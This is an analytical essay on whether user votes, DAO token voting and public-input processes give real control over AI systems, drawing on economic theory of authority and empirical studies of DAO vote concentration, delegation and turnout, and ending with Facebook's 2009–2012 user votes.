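# Whether collective governance of AI systems gives real control

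## What collective governance and real control mean

Collective governance of AI means giving people outside a developer's management some part in deciding what an AI system does. They may be a chatbot's users, holders of a digital token, a sample of citizens, or a board acting for any of these groups. The usual argument for it starts with how few organizations make these decisions now. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, cites a Stanford University finding that industry produced more than 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a handful of executives and officials make the important choices in private meetings, and cites a poll in which 86 percent of Americans backed independent safety standards even if development slowed. OpenAI agrees in principle. Its *Our principles* calls for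 key decisions about AI to be made through democratic processes, not by AI labs alone.

Suppose the users of a chatbot vote by a large majority that it must stop writing political messages aimed at individual voters. The company that built the chatbot runs it on its own servers and would rather not change it. The users have control if the change takes effect anyway, but they have only given advice if it depends on the company choosing to act.

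OpenAI has run a similar process without the vote. According to its *Collective alignment* (2025), the company asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries in August 2025 to rank possible answers to sensitive prompts. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants agreed about 80 percent of the time with an AI model that ranked the same answers by the Spec. Where they disagreed, OpenAI drafted changes and reviewed them internally, adopting some, deferring others and setting the rest aside. It did not check its final proposals with the participants, and it warned that the higher a change sat in the Spec's order of instructions, the less likely the company was to adopt it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes such exercises as a way to "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used", but in this one the company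 made the final decision at every step.

### Weights, keys, tokens and contracts

A company that hosts a model controls it through the weights, the system prompt and the inference keys. The weights are the numbers the model acquired in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run and alter the model. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that an operator gives the model before the user's message, and editing it can change the model's behavior without changing the weights. An inference key is a credential for a hosted model. One kind lets its holder run the model, and another lets its holder grant that access to others and withdraw it. A community with only the first kind can use the model until somebody switches the key off.

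Each of these is a control point, a step where whoever is in control can change, block or reverse what the model does. The key holder is the person or organization that actually controls that step, even if the charter assigns it to someone else.

Much of the experience with binding votes comes from decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), whose members vote on changes to software and on the use of shared funds. A DAO runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep in agreement. Its rules are smart contracts, which are programs that run as written when their conditions are met. Members vote with governance tokens, which anyone can usually buy and sell. According to *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026), members' voting power is usually proportional to the tokens they control, so a DAO vote is more like a shareholder vote than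 a public election.

DAOs run on code, but many also rely on a multisig, an account that acts only when a set number of named signers approve, for example four of seven. In *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, Hassan and De Filippi (2021) list the features that most definitions of a DAO share, and add that it is unclear how far other mechanisms can overrule the code.

### The right to decide and the power to decide

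Economists distinguished the right to decide from effective control over decisions well before blockchains existed. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the first formal authority and the second real authority. Their example is a company in which shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp proposals from the divisions.

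Their model has a principal, who holds formal authority, and an agent, who works for her. They face several projects that look identical until someone investigates. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the agent with probability *e*; for both of them, a better chance of learning costs more effort. If the principal is informed, she picks her favorite project, which is worth *B* to her. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favorite. She accepts it, because it is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* is a number above 0 and at most 1 that measures how well their interests match. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is therefore

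*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of her effort. Put in *E* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.9. The principal makes the choice 10 percent of the time and the agent makes it 81 percent of the time, though she could overrule him in every single case. She doesn't, because she would be choosing blind.

Aghion and Tirole list conditions that give an agent more real authority, including an overloaded principal, urgent decisions, and several principals who share the benefit of stepping in. A crowd of token holders or users is likely to meet all of these conditions. Each member has to do the full work of studying a proposal but gets only a small share of the gain from a better decision, while the company's engineers are paid to study the same question.

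That is one way to lose control, and better-informed voters would remedy it. But in the model, the principal can always overrule the agent. The users in the political-messages case may know exactly what they want, agree on it, and still be unable to make the change. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) addresses a problem closer to theirs. It divides rights over an asset into specific rights, which a contract lists, and residual rights, which are all the others. The asset's owner holds the residual rights. Suppose a publisher orders a number of copies from a printer, the book sells well, and the contract doesn't mention a second run. The owner of the printing press decides whether there is one.

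A charter for the chatbot has the same gap. It may give users a vote on political messages but not cover next year's model, the voice version, or a cheaper product. The company decides all of those without breaking any promise. Because the field changes so fast, the charter will leave out many things that nobody thought to include.

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, define ownership of an asset as the power to exclude others from it, and they show how this gives the owner power over people. In their example, a chef can learn a new cuisine, at a cost to himself of 100, to provide a service on a yacht that is worth 240 to a tycoon. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon. He can expect a third of the 240, or 80, so he does not learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper can be replaced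 and the chef bargains only with the tycoon. He can then expect half, or 120, so he learns it. The chef therefore has more reason to serve the tycoon when the tycoon controls access to the yacht. The engineers who would have to carry out the users' vote are in the chef's position. They need the company's machines and weights to do their work, which gives them a reason to put the company's wishes before the users'.

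Hart and Moore also distinguish control of an asset from the right to its profits. A token can pay its holder a share of a model's revenue without giving the holder any say over the model.

The yacht analogy is limited because a model, unlike a yacht, can be copied. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer stop others from running their own versions, although it still decides what its own service runs. A community can also own a model from the start. *AI as commons* (Kostakis and Tympas, 2025) describes Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that collected 310 hours of speech from 2,500 people in ten days, bought its own processors and trained a language model locally. No outside company can use control of the weights to overrule it. But owning the hardware does not establish whether the 2,500 speakers could overrule Te Hiku Media.

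### One decision from start to finish

Voting is one of several stages of governance, and a key holder needs to control only one of them. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 48 large DAOs stage by stage, and its stages fit the chatbot case well.

Somebody must propose the change before anyone can vote on it. In 19 of the 48 DAOs, only members with a minimum amount of voting power can propose changes, and in 13, only certain trusted accounts can. Only two let anyone propose, and one of those, Maker, shows only its core team's proposals on its voting site. If the chatbot company alone decides what goes to a vote, users may never get to vote on political messages.

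A DAO normally sets a quorum, the minimum number of votes a proposal needs to be valid. In many DAOs, a few large token holders have most of the voting power, and the key holder may also own tokens.

After the vote, someone certifies the result by checking that the proposal met the rules, and someone carries it out. Half of the 48 DAOs vote on-chain, where the vote itself can trigger the change. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) describes a common design in which a proposal already contains executable code when someone submits it. If the proposal wins a majority and meets the quorum, the code runs after a fixed delay. The other half vote off-chain. A separate platform records the votes, and in almost all of these DAOs the signers of a multisig must then carry out the result. Pahari and colleagues call such votes non-binding because the signers can block an approved proposal by not executing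 it.

The chatbot vote is off-chain in this sense, whatever technology counts the ballots, because an employee has to edit the system prompt or retrain the model to carry out the result.

Last, someone may be able to cancel the decision. In a DAO called Venus, a majority of the votes backed a proposal to take control of the shared funds, and the holder of a veto canceled it. The veto saved the money, but the same power could also override a vote when nobody is trying to steal anything. With a hosted model, a decision can be undone later and less visibly. For example, the company could make the change in March and then release a version in June without it.

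### Four tests of control

Four questions separate control from advice.

1. Can the body decide against the key holder's wishes? It cannot if the key holder picks the questions, appoints the members or has enough votes to win.
2. Does the decision take effect without the key holder's help?
3. Can the key holder reverse it alone?
4. Can outsiders check that the key holder carried it out?

An on-chain vote in a DAO that has no veto and no dominant holder does well on all four criteria, provided that nobody has kept an admin key, a credential for changing the software without a new vote. The same vote held off-chain fails the criterion of taking effect without help. OpenAI's 2025 exercise fails the first three criteria. It does better on checking, because the company published its data along with the Spec, so outsiders can compare the two. It is harder to check whether the model then follows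 the Spec.

Users who need the key holder's help may still get their way if a court would order the company to obey. This depends on whether they have standing to sue and how long a case would take. A decision can also pass the tests and still be unwise. The vote in Venus, for example, would have been a disaster if it had been binding.

The closest published counterpart is a scale in *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) for how much power an authority, such as a company, transfers to a democratic process. At level 0, the company decides alone. At level 1, the process informs the company's decisions. At level 2, the output takes effect by default unless the company amends or vetoes it through a predefined procedure. From level 3 up, the output is binding as far as it is feasible. Level 4 adds the power to start such processes, and level 5 adds the power to redesign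 them. Ovadya and colleagues separately assess whether a company has committed to obey and whether it can bind itself, technically or legally. This distinction matters because a company can announce a binding vote and still keep the power to override it.

They also show that one institution can be at two levels. They put the Oversight Board of Meta, the owner of Facebook, at level 4 for its rulings on individual posts and at level 1 for its policy opinions, which Meta may decline to follow. So whether a board has power depends on which decision is being considered.

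### Three forms, and why DAOs come first

Proposals for collective governance of AI come in three main forms. One is token voting. In VentureBeat, the political scientist Andrew Hall proposes that companies give up the power to set a model's central guardrails and give users binding authority over them. Hall would still let companies veto certain kinds of proposals, and how much control users gain depends on how many proposals that exception covers.

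Public-input processes are surveys, assemblies or votes through which a developer asks outsiders how a model should behave. Their advocates promise systems that reflect what the public wants. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* (2024) describes gathering input as only part of the job and lists the capacity "to actually compel action" as a further goal. Boards and trusts are meant to give a small standing body legal powers that management cannot simply ignore.

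DAOs are the best place to start because outsiders can inspect so much of them. To find out who held which powers, Pahari and colleagues read the contracts on a public site that checks published source code against the running code. They also collected the off-chain votes from the platform that hosts them. *The On-Chain and Off-Chain Mechanisms of DAO-to-DAO Voting (2026)* goes further, using the blockchain's logs to trace which multisigs voted in which DAO. Outsiders can't inspect a company's servers in the same way to see which employees can replace a model's weights.

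The records are incomplete. They show addresses, but one person can have many addresses or a private agreement with the owners of others. The 48 DAOs are also a selected group of active, rich organizations open to anyone who buys or earns a vote. And a smart contract can move a DAO's money by itself, but it cannot move model weights on a company's server. That makes DAOs a favorable case for collective control. If a DAO's vote depends on a few large holders or a few signers, a vote on somebody else's model will probably have the same weakness, and outsiders will be less likely to notice it.

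## How voting power is distributed in DAOs

Members of a DAO cannot overrule someone who has enough votes to win alone. Votes come from tokens, and the blockchain shows how many tokens each address, or wallet, holds. But the same token can look highly concentrated or hardly concentrated at all, depending on which measure researchers use and whose wallets they count.

### Three measures of concentration

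Take a DAO with ten holders, who own 40, 15, 10, 10, 5, 5, 5, 4, 3 and 3 percent of its tokens.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 when one of many holders owns everything. To compute it, add up the differences between all pairs of holders and scale the result:

*G* = Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| / (2*n* Σ*ᵢ* *xᵢ*),

where *xᵢ* is what holder *i* owns and *n* is the number of holders. The ten holders have a Gini of 0.46.

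The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) comes from antitrust, where regulators use it to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. Square each holder's share and add up the squares:

*HHI* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *sₙ*².

Squaring the shares gives large holders most of the weight. In the example, the index is 0.213, and the biggest holder contributes 0.16. Many authors write the shares as percentages, which turns 0.213 into about 2,130. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated.

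The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of holders who have a majority between them. Rank the shares from largest to smallest, and it is the smallest *k* for which

*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *sₖ* > 1/2.

Here the top two holders have 55 percent, so the coefficient is 2.

If 990 more people each receive a tiny fraction of a token, the Gini rises from 0.46 to more than 0.99. The other two measures barely change, and nobody becomes more or less able to win a vote. Popular tokens have hundreds of thousands of small wallets, so their Gini is almost guaranteed to be close to 1 and is a poor measure of control. *Designing a Token Economy* (2026) recommends treating the Gini and Nakamoto coefficients as signals, not complete measures. The Nakamoto coefficient is the more useful of the two for judging who can win a vote.

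A holder's share of the votes can differ from their share of the power. Suppose three holders have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. The Banzhaf index counts how often each holder is decisive, meaning that a winning group would lose without them. The winning groups are 50 with 49, 50 with 1, and all three together. The holder of 50 is decisive in all three groups, while each of the others is decisive only when paired with the holder of 50. That makes five decisive positions, so the holder of 50 has 3/5 of the power, and the holders of 49 and 1 have 1/5 each.

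In the ten-holder DAO, the holder of 40 percent would decide the result 91 percent of the time if the other nine each voted by coin toss.

### Who owns the tokens

Born, Gati and colleagues, in *Who to regulate?*, a European Central Bank working paper of March 2026, tried to put names to the largest holders in four DAOs. Aave and MakerDAO run lending services, Uniswap runs an exchange for digital assets, and Ampleforth runs a token whose supply adjusts automatically to its price. The researchers took one snapshot in late 2022 and another in May 2023. The second looked like this:

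| DAO | Addresses holding the token | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aave | 160,973 | 48% | 58% | 83% |
| Ampleforth | 26,271 | 59% | 67% | 93% |
| MakerDAO | 94,766 | 38% | 50% | 84% |
| Uniswap | 369,611 | 46% | 53% | 85% |

None of these shares had moved by more than five percentage points since the first snapshot.

Many of the tokens were held by the projects themselves or by exchanges where people trade them. At Uniswap, addresses tied to the project held 43 percent in late 2022 and exchanges held 3 percent. At Aave, exchanges held 22 percent. Born and colleagues put the combined share of projects and exchanges at around half or more, but their own figures for Ampleforth add up to less than a quarter.

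The researchers could not tell whether a project's tokens belonged to its founders, its developers or its treasury, the fund that members control by vote. The distinction matters because members can decide what to do with a treasury, while founders can use their own tokens to outvote the members. At its launch in 2020, Uniswap set aside 45 percent of its tokens for the treasury and 40 percent for the team, investors and advisers, and gave 15 percent to the community.

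The researchers searched forums, social media and code repositories but could not identify 25 of the 68 top voters across the four DAOs in the first period. Most of the 68 were delegates, who cast votes that others had assigned to them. In the second period, the researchers could not identify 23 of 50. Those they identified in the first period included 14 individuals, 13 blockchain companies, 8 student blockchain societies and 5 venture capital or hedge funds. Uniswap's top voter was the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. With so many top voters unidentified, a DAO that wanted to stop insiders from voting would have trouble enforcing the rule.

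The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found Gini coefficients of 0.97 to 0.99 in the ten biggest DAOs, according to DL News' *New Cambridge research finds ‘shocking’ concentration of power in DAO governance*. *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer, 2022) cites a Gini of 0.85 for wealth in the United States. Because tokens are wealth, this is a closer comparison than the one DL News uses, South Africa's 0.63 for income, the highest for any country, and it makes the gap much smaller. The Cambridge team also counted every wallet that held any tokens, however few. Its finding that 121 wallets held almost 73 percent of Aave's supply is more informative.

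### Who casts the votes

A token affects a decision only if somebody votes with it. Counting votes instead of tokens usually leaves even fewer people in charge.

*Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, a paper in the journal Management Science, covers 570 DAOs from July 2020 to September 2024. On average, the top three voters cast 68 percent of the votes, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of concentration, was 0.32 for votes cast, far above the antitrust threshold of 0.18. In half of the weekly observations, the average number of voters was 28 or fewer. In *Understanding Blockchain Governance*, Messias, Pahari and colleagues (2023) found that it took an average of 2.84 voters to supply half the votes on a proposal at the lending service Compound. At Uniswap, the top voter cast an average of 46 percent of the votes up to April 2022, according to *Vote Delegation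 in DeFi Governance* (2025). *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* lists five more empirical papers that found highly concentrated voting power, including one by Appel and Grennan from 2023.

The rules for turning tokens into votes contribute to the concentration of voting power. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) points to registration, delegation and staking (locking up tokens).

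Voting power has become slightly less concentrated in some DAOs. In *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs*, Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2023) saw a slight trend toward decentralization, although fewer than ten participants still controlled a majority in 17 of the 21 DAOs they studied. Kimelman's master's thesis, *A Longitudinal Analysis of DAO Decentralization*, followed 33 DAOs using data from 2021 to 2023. The Nakamoto coefficient rose at Aave and Uniswap, but most DAOs showed no such improvement, and voting power became more concentrated in those that issue stablecoins (tokens meant to hold a steady price). In about a third of the 33, the average coefficient was below two, so at times a single voter had a majority.

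*The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Kitzler, Balietti and colleagues, 2023) examines the voting power of contributors, people with a role in the project itself. In at least 7.5 percent of DAOs, contributors on average held enough votes to control decisions. In 20 percent, they had decided at least one proposal by themselves. These DAOs most closely resemble a company that lets its users vote but keeps most of the votes for itself.

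However, large voters rarely seem to force anything through. Fritsch and colleagues checked how often each Compound delegate could have changed a result by switching sides. Four of the largest delegates had most of this potential power, and one of them could have reversed five of the nine votes it took part in. But as a group, the biggest delegates, who together had at least 90 percent of the votes, disagreed with everyone else on only 6 of Compound's 84 proposals and 1 of Uniswap's 10.

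That is mildly reassuring, but it has several possible explanations. Large and small holders may want the same things, since both gain when the token's price rises. Small holders may copy the large ones. Or people may not bother to propose anything the large holders would reject, which would give the large holders a veto that doesn't appear in the voting record. This last explanation would fit Messias and colleagues' finding that Compound proposals received 89 percent support on average.

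### What wallet counts get wrong

The Uniswap Foundation replied that the European Central Bank paper used old data. The data were almost three years old, but newer data look similar. Liu, Ji and Lin (2026), in *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts*, found that the ten largest addresses held 51.7 percent of Uniswap's tokens in June 2026, compared with 53 percent in May 2023. One of the ten is a burn address, where tokens are sent so that nobody can use them again, and it holds 10.8 percent of the supply. The other nine hold about 46 percent of the rest.

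Age is the smaller problem. Liu and colleagues calculated Uniswap's HHI in several defensible ways, on the scale where 1,800 is highly concentrated:

- With every address that held tokens, it was 872.
- Without the burn address and the project's own wallets, it was 109.
- With only the addresses that had moved tokens in the previous 90 days, it was 2,336.

The Gini changed by less than 0.003 across the whole range.

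The right number depends on who could use the tokens to vote. Burned tokens should always be excluded, and so should treasury tokens if only a vote of the members can release them. Founders' tokens should be counted. Exchange wallets are harder to classify. One wallet may hold the tokens of thousands of customers, which makes ownership look more concentrated than it is, but the exchange could also vote with those tokens. Messias and colleagues report that exchanges typically promise not to, and that outsiders can check this by watching the exchanges' public wallets.

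The opposite error is to count one person as many. Suppose the 40 percent holder in the ten-holder DAO moves the tokens into eight wallets of 5 percent each. The HHI falls from 0.213 to 0.073 and the Nakamoto coefficient rises from 2 to 7, although the same person still controls 40 percent of the votes. Holders can have legitimate reasons to split their tokens. In the DAOs that Fritsch and colleagues studied, a wallet could assign its votes to only one delegate, so a holder who wanted to support several delegates needed several wallets. Fritsch and colleagues traced transfers and found groups of wallets that probably had a single owner. When Liu and colleagues merged some of the addresses that they could link to the same organization, Uniswap's HHI rose from 872 to 962. Nobody knows how much higher it would be if every owner's addresses were merged.

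They also found that two addresses together had enough votes to meet Uniswap's quorum, which matters more for control. Others could still outvote these addresses, but only if enough of them voted.

### Voters who act together

Even a perfect list of owners would not show which of them vote together. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure based on blocs instead of wallets. It groups voters who gain and lose from the same outcomes, then calculates the entropy of the groups' shares of voting power. Entropy is high when many blocs are of similar size and low when one dominates.

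The standard formula for entropy is −Σ*p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each bloc's share of the voting power. For four independent voters with 25 percent each, the entropy is 2 bits. If three of them have the same interests, there are only two blocs, with 75 and 25 percent, and the entropy drops to 0.81 bits, although a wallet count would be the same in both cases.

Besides shared interests, blocs can form because voters follow a respected member to protect their own reputation, or because someone pays them. Fábrega and colleagues also count apathy as a centralizing force. In their example, holders of half the tokens don't vote, and the smaller holders who do vote favor a proposal by two to one. Large holders with 12.6 percent of all tokens can then defeat it. The smaller voters hold 37.4 percent, which splits into 24.9 for and 12.5 against, and the large holders bring the total against to 25.1.

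Nobody can observe what voters want, so the researchers estimate it from public data such as voting history. In that data, agreement can look like coordination. If voters unanimously pass a proposal to fix a dangerous bug, they look like a single bloc even if they each decided separately. In a DAO like Compound, where nearly everything passes easily, the few contested votes are much better evidence.

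Breaking up blocs also increases the risk of systemic bribery. Fábrega and colleagues prove that this risk rises as a DAO becomes more decentralized by their measure.

### Do large holders do harm?

Concentrated votes would matter less if large holders used them for everyone's benefit. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* offers a model of when they would not. A large holder, or whale, owns a fraction *y*₀ of the tokens. A proposal would destroy a fraction *θ* of their total value *P*, but it would give the whale a private benefit *B*, for example by draining a shared fund. Small holders oppose it, so the whale has to own half the tokens to pass it. The whale goes ahead if

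*B* > *θPy*₀ + *C*,

where *θPy*₀ is the loss on the whale's own tokens and *C* is the extra cost of buying the missing votes and selling them later.

Suppose the tokens are worth $100 million and the proposal would destroy a fifth of that. This example ignores the cost of selling and assumes that the extra cost of buying, in millions of dollars, is 0.01 times the square of the percentage points bought. A whale with 10 percent loses $2 million on its own tokens and pays $16 million extra to buy another 40 points, so its private benefit must be above $18 million. A whale with 90 percent buys nothing but loses $18 million, so its threshold is the same. A whale with 45 percent loses $9 million and pays only $0.25 million extra, so its threshold is $9.25 million. The most dangerous whale is therefore one close to a majority, because it needs to buy few tokens and loses less than a larger holder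 would.

The data partly support this. The paper measures growth by the value of assets deposited with a DAO's service. When the HHI of votes was one standard deviation (0.27) higher, deposits grew 3.9 percentage points less in the following week. But that figure uses only the linear part of the estimate. The harm from further concentration shrinks as the HHI rises and disappears at 0.67. At the average HHI of 0.32, the slope is about half as steep as the linear part alone implies. Growth in the number of users follows the same pattern.

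Decline could cause concentration if a struggling DAO loses its small voters first. To address this, the paper looks at 138 DAOs that gave away tokens, which lowered the HHI by about 0.07, and finds similar results using only the concentration predicted from these giveaways and a few control variables. This evidence helps but is not conclusive, because a giveaway also advertises the DAO and could raise growth by itself. The Cambridge analysis also found that a few large wallets held most of the tokens within weeks of such giveaways, which is another reason for caution.

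According to the model, making it harder for large token holders to sell after a vote should protect small holders. In DAOs that tied votes to locked or staked tokens, deposits did grow faster, by 5.6 to 7.2 percentage points a week, and user growth was 3.5 to 5.7 points higher. The user growth is better evidence because locked tokens can themselves count as deposits.

### The comparison with listed companies

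Born and colleagues note that in listed companies, as in DAOs, many owners do not vote and a small group of regular voters shapes the results. But turnout is far higher in listed companies. Fritsch and colleagues cite a participation rate of about 70 percent among shareholders of US companies, while votes at Compound and Uniswap drew less than 10 percent of all tokens on average.

The larger difference between DAOs and companies is how well they protect small owners. Shareholders usually vote once a year, after receiving background documents, and leave routine matters to a board that has legal duties to them. Token holders vote on everything, all year round, and often have to piece the facts together from forums and private chat groups. Companies must also follow disclosure rules, which DAOs mostly lack. A 40 percent holder is therefore more worrying in a DAO than in a listed company, even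 if the HHI is the same.

Large shareholders can also be useful, because they have more reason than small ones to study a decision and stand up to management. The Management Science model leaves out this benefit because it assumes that a DAO has no managers. But many prominent DAOs, including Uniswap, work alongside a foundation or a core development team, as the paper notes. A large holder who is independent of that team may be the only voter able to challenge it, but one who belongs to it makes a challenge hopeless, and the concentration measures don't distinguish between the two.

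## Who votes, and what low turnout and delegation do

Large holders decide so many DAO votes partly because most other holders stay away. For a small holder that is usually the sensible choice. Voting pays only if

*pB* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that this one vote decides the outcome, *B* is what the better outcome is worth to the voter, and *C* is the cost of voting, including the time it takes to study the proposal.

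Suppose a good decision would raise a token's price by 2 percent. A member with $1,000 of tokens would gain $20. If that member has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the result, voting is worth a fifth of a cent, far less than the value of an hour spent reading the proposal. A holder with $10 million of tokens would gain $200,000 and, with a 1 in 5 chance of deciding the result, should be willing to spend up to $40,000 on evaluating the same proposal, which takes no longer to read. In a token vote, both the gain and the chance of deciding the result grow with a member's holdings, so the expected gain from voting grows faster than the holdings do. This helps explain why the votes cast are usually more concentrated than the tokens.

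The formula also predicts that people will vote less in large DAOs, where *p* is smaller. In *Evaluating DAO Sustainability and Longevity Through On-Chain Governance Metrics*, Meneguzzo, Schifanella and colleagues (2025) studied 50 DAOs and found that participation tended to be higher in smaller ones. In the median DAO, 4.16 percent of the addresses with voting rights had ever cast a vote or made a proposal. The share that votes on any one proposal is normally lower still, because this figure covers a DAO's whole life.

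The evidence is less clear on whether a dominant holder discourages others from participating. In a sample of 100 DAOs, Sharma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Future of Algorithmic Organization*, found that DAOs with more grassroots participation tended to have less concentrated voting power. But Meneguzzo and colleagues found no significant link between participation and the largest holder's share.

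Reported turnout is higher in DAOs on a blockchain called the Internet Computer, averaging about 64 percent of voting power according to *Democracy for DAOs* (2025). But only locked tokens carry votes there, so the figure leaves out holders who never locked theirs to take part in governance.

### How few votes can win

A bloc wins if it has more than half of the votes cast. If turnout is the share of all existing votes that are cast, the bloc therefore needs more than half that share. At 10 percent turnout, just over 5 percent of all votes is enough, even if everyone else who votes is opposed.

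The 10 percent here includes the bloc's own votes. If 10 percent of all votes have already been cast against a proposal, the bloc needs more than another 10 percent to pass it. Usually the other voters are divided, and the bloc needs much less. If 6 percent of all votes are against and 4 percent are in favor, a bloc with just over 2 percent changes the result.

Attackers have emptied DAO treasuries by using low turnout to win votes with a small share of the tokens. A company that let its users vote with tokens and kept 6 percent for itself could win votes the same way.

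A high quorum stops a small bloc from passing proposals, but it also helps anyone who wants the vote to fail. With a quorum of 30 percent and turnout of 10 percent, no proposal passes.

### Rules that shrink the electorate

*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* covers 48 large DAOs, and 36 of them require holders to register their tokens before voting with them. On average, holders had registered only 21 percent of outstanding tokens, excluding the treasury and tokens not yet released to their owners. At that average, just over 10.5 percent of outstanding tokens would be enough to win a vote, even if holders voted with every registered token.

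Registration can usefully stop a DAO's own treasury from voting, along with tokens that employees have not yet earned. But on average, more than 10 percent of outstanding tokens are held on exchanges, and another 3.5 percent are in automated markets and lending services, where they earn a return. Many of those services offer no way to register to vote. In 14 of the 36 DAOs, exchanges and services like these hold more tokens than all registered voters combined.

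Exchanges could register the tokens themselves, but then the exchanges would have the votes. When Binance, the largest exchange, registered to vote at Uniswap in 2022, public outcry forced it to withdraw, and it called the registration a mistake. At Lido, where holders can vote without registering, Binance is the largest holder and could guarantee the result of a vote, according to the researchers.

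Fifteen of the DAOs also make voters stake their tokens, which locks them for a period. This stops someone from buying tokens, voting to raid the treasury and selling the next day. None of the DAOs with staking has suffered that kind of attack. But some locks are very long. Curve, Angle and Frax give the most votes, and the largest share of profits, to people who lock their tokens for four years. Balancer's maximum is one year.

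Many holders want the profits without locking up their tokens. An intermediary locks the tokens for them and gets the votes, and in return the holders receive a substitute token that pays most of the profit and can be traded freely. Convex now has 53 percent of the votes in Curve, StakeDAO has 57 percent in Angle, and Aura has 65 percent in Balancer. Each of these DAOs has ended up with a single majority voter because of a rule that was supposed to make voters care about the long run. An intermediary may poll its own token holders before it votes, but that moves the decision to a different electorate.

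### Delegation

Delegation should raise turnout, because members who have no time to follow proposals can give their votes to someone who does. It could also spread power if a large inactive holder divided their votes among several active people. But most DAOs allow only one delegate per wallet, so all of a wallet's votes go to the same person.

The effect of delegation varies a lot between DAOs. In a fifth of the 48 DAOs, the ten largest delegates' share of the voting power was more than 5 percentage points higher than that of the ten largest direct voters. At Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, the gap was 19.5 points. The gap was negligible in about 40 percent of the DAOs that allow delegation, because few people delegated. Whether their votes were delegated or their own, the top ten had more than half of the voting power in 39 of the 48 DAOs.

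*Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025) examines five DAOs, using records up to June 2025. The 16 largest delegates held half of all delegated votes at Uniswap, and the 13 largest held half at Compound. At ENS, which runs a naming system for blockchain addresses, a single delegate held half. That delegate may have less power than this share suggests, because holders had registered only about 4 percent of all ENS tokens by September 2025, and half of that is about 2 percent of the supply.

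Messias and Ide partly blame the websites where people choose delegates. On Tally, a popular one, users could sort delegates by voting power or by number of supporters. They argue that this made the largest delegates the easiest to find and brought them more votes. This is plausible, but they did not compare token holders who saw different rankings. They also conclude that holders often choose delegates who don't share their priorities. They base this on sorting 391 forum users into groups by interest, which does not show how often delegates voted against the wishes of the holders who chose them.

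Delegated votes may also go unused. In *What Happens When Anyone Can Be Your Representative?*, Hall and Miyazaki (2024) studied 18 DAOs from 2021 to 2023. Token holders had delegated about 17 percent of voting power, and the average delegate voted on only 33 percent of proposals. Those who already voted often were the most likely to delegate, so delegation mostly gave active members another option and did less to bring in people who ignored governance.

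### When there is too much to vote on

*C* depends on how many proposals a member has to read. In *Monitoring Limits in DAO Governance*, Tchuente (2026) tests whether a heavier workload leaves control with fewer people, using data on 136 DAOs from the second quarter of 2020 to the third quarter of 2022. Tchuente compares each DAO with itself over time, removes changes common to all DAOs in a quarter, and looks for a number of proposals at which the relationship between workload and control changes.

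When there are fewer than about 9 proposals a quarter, a 10 percent increase in proposals goes with a rise of roughly 11 percent in the number of people who vote at least once. Above that level, the same increase goes with a rise of only about 6 percent. The concentration of votes cast, measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), falls as proposals increase to about 17 a quarter and rises beyond that.

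Past the bend, doubling the number of proposals raises the index only slightly, by about 0.02 from an average of 0.30. When Tchuente uses the share of the top three voters instead, the bend is not statistically significant. Its location is also very uncertain, since resampling the DAOs puts the participation bend anywhere from 2 to 34 proposals a quarter. Tchuente presents the results as descriptive because a dispute among members could both increase the number of proposals and change who votes.

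Tchuente gets much stronger results when measuring workload as proposals per active voter. These results deserve less weight because a DAO where few people vote has, almost by definition, many proposals per voter and concentrated votes. Tchuente gets a similar pattern when dividing by the number of recorded voters instead, but that measure has much the same problem.

The evidence that overload causes concentration is suggestive at best. Still, it is a reason to be wary of governance plans that ask users to vote on everything, since an AI company makes far more than 17 decisions a quarter about how its models behave.

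### Facebook's three votes

All of this might look like a problem with tokens. Facebook tried one vote per person, and turnout was far worse.

In February 2009, Facebook changed its terms in a way that let it keep using people's information after they left. After users protested, the company backed down and offered them a vote on future changes to its site rules. According to *A Democracy called Facebook?* by Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, a proposal went to a vote if it drew 7,000 comments. The result was binding if at least 30 percent of active users (those who had logged in during the previous 30 days) took part, and advisory otherwise.

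| Vote | Votes cast | Share of users | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | More than 600,000 | 0.32% | About 75% for the new rules | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | Under 0.04% | 87% against the changes | Adopted them |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 0.06% | 88% against the changes | Adopted them |

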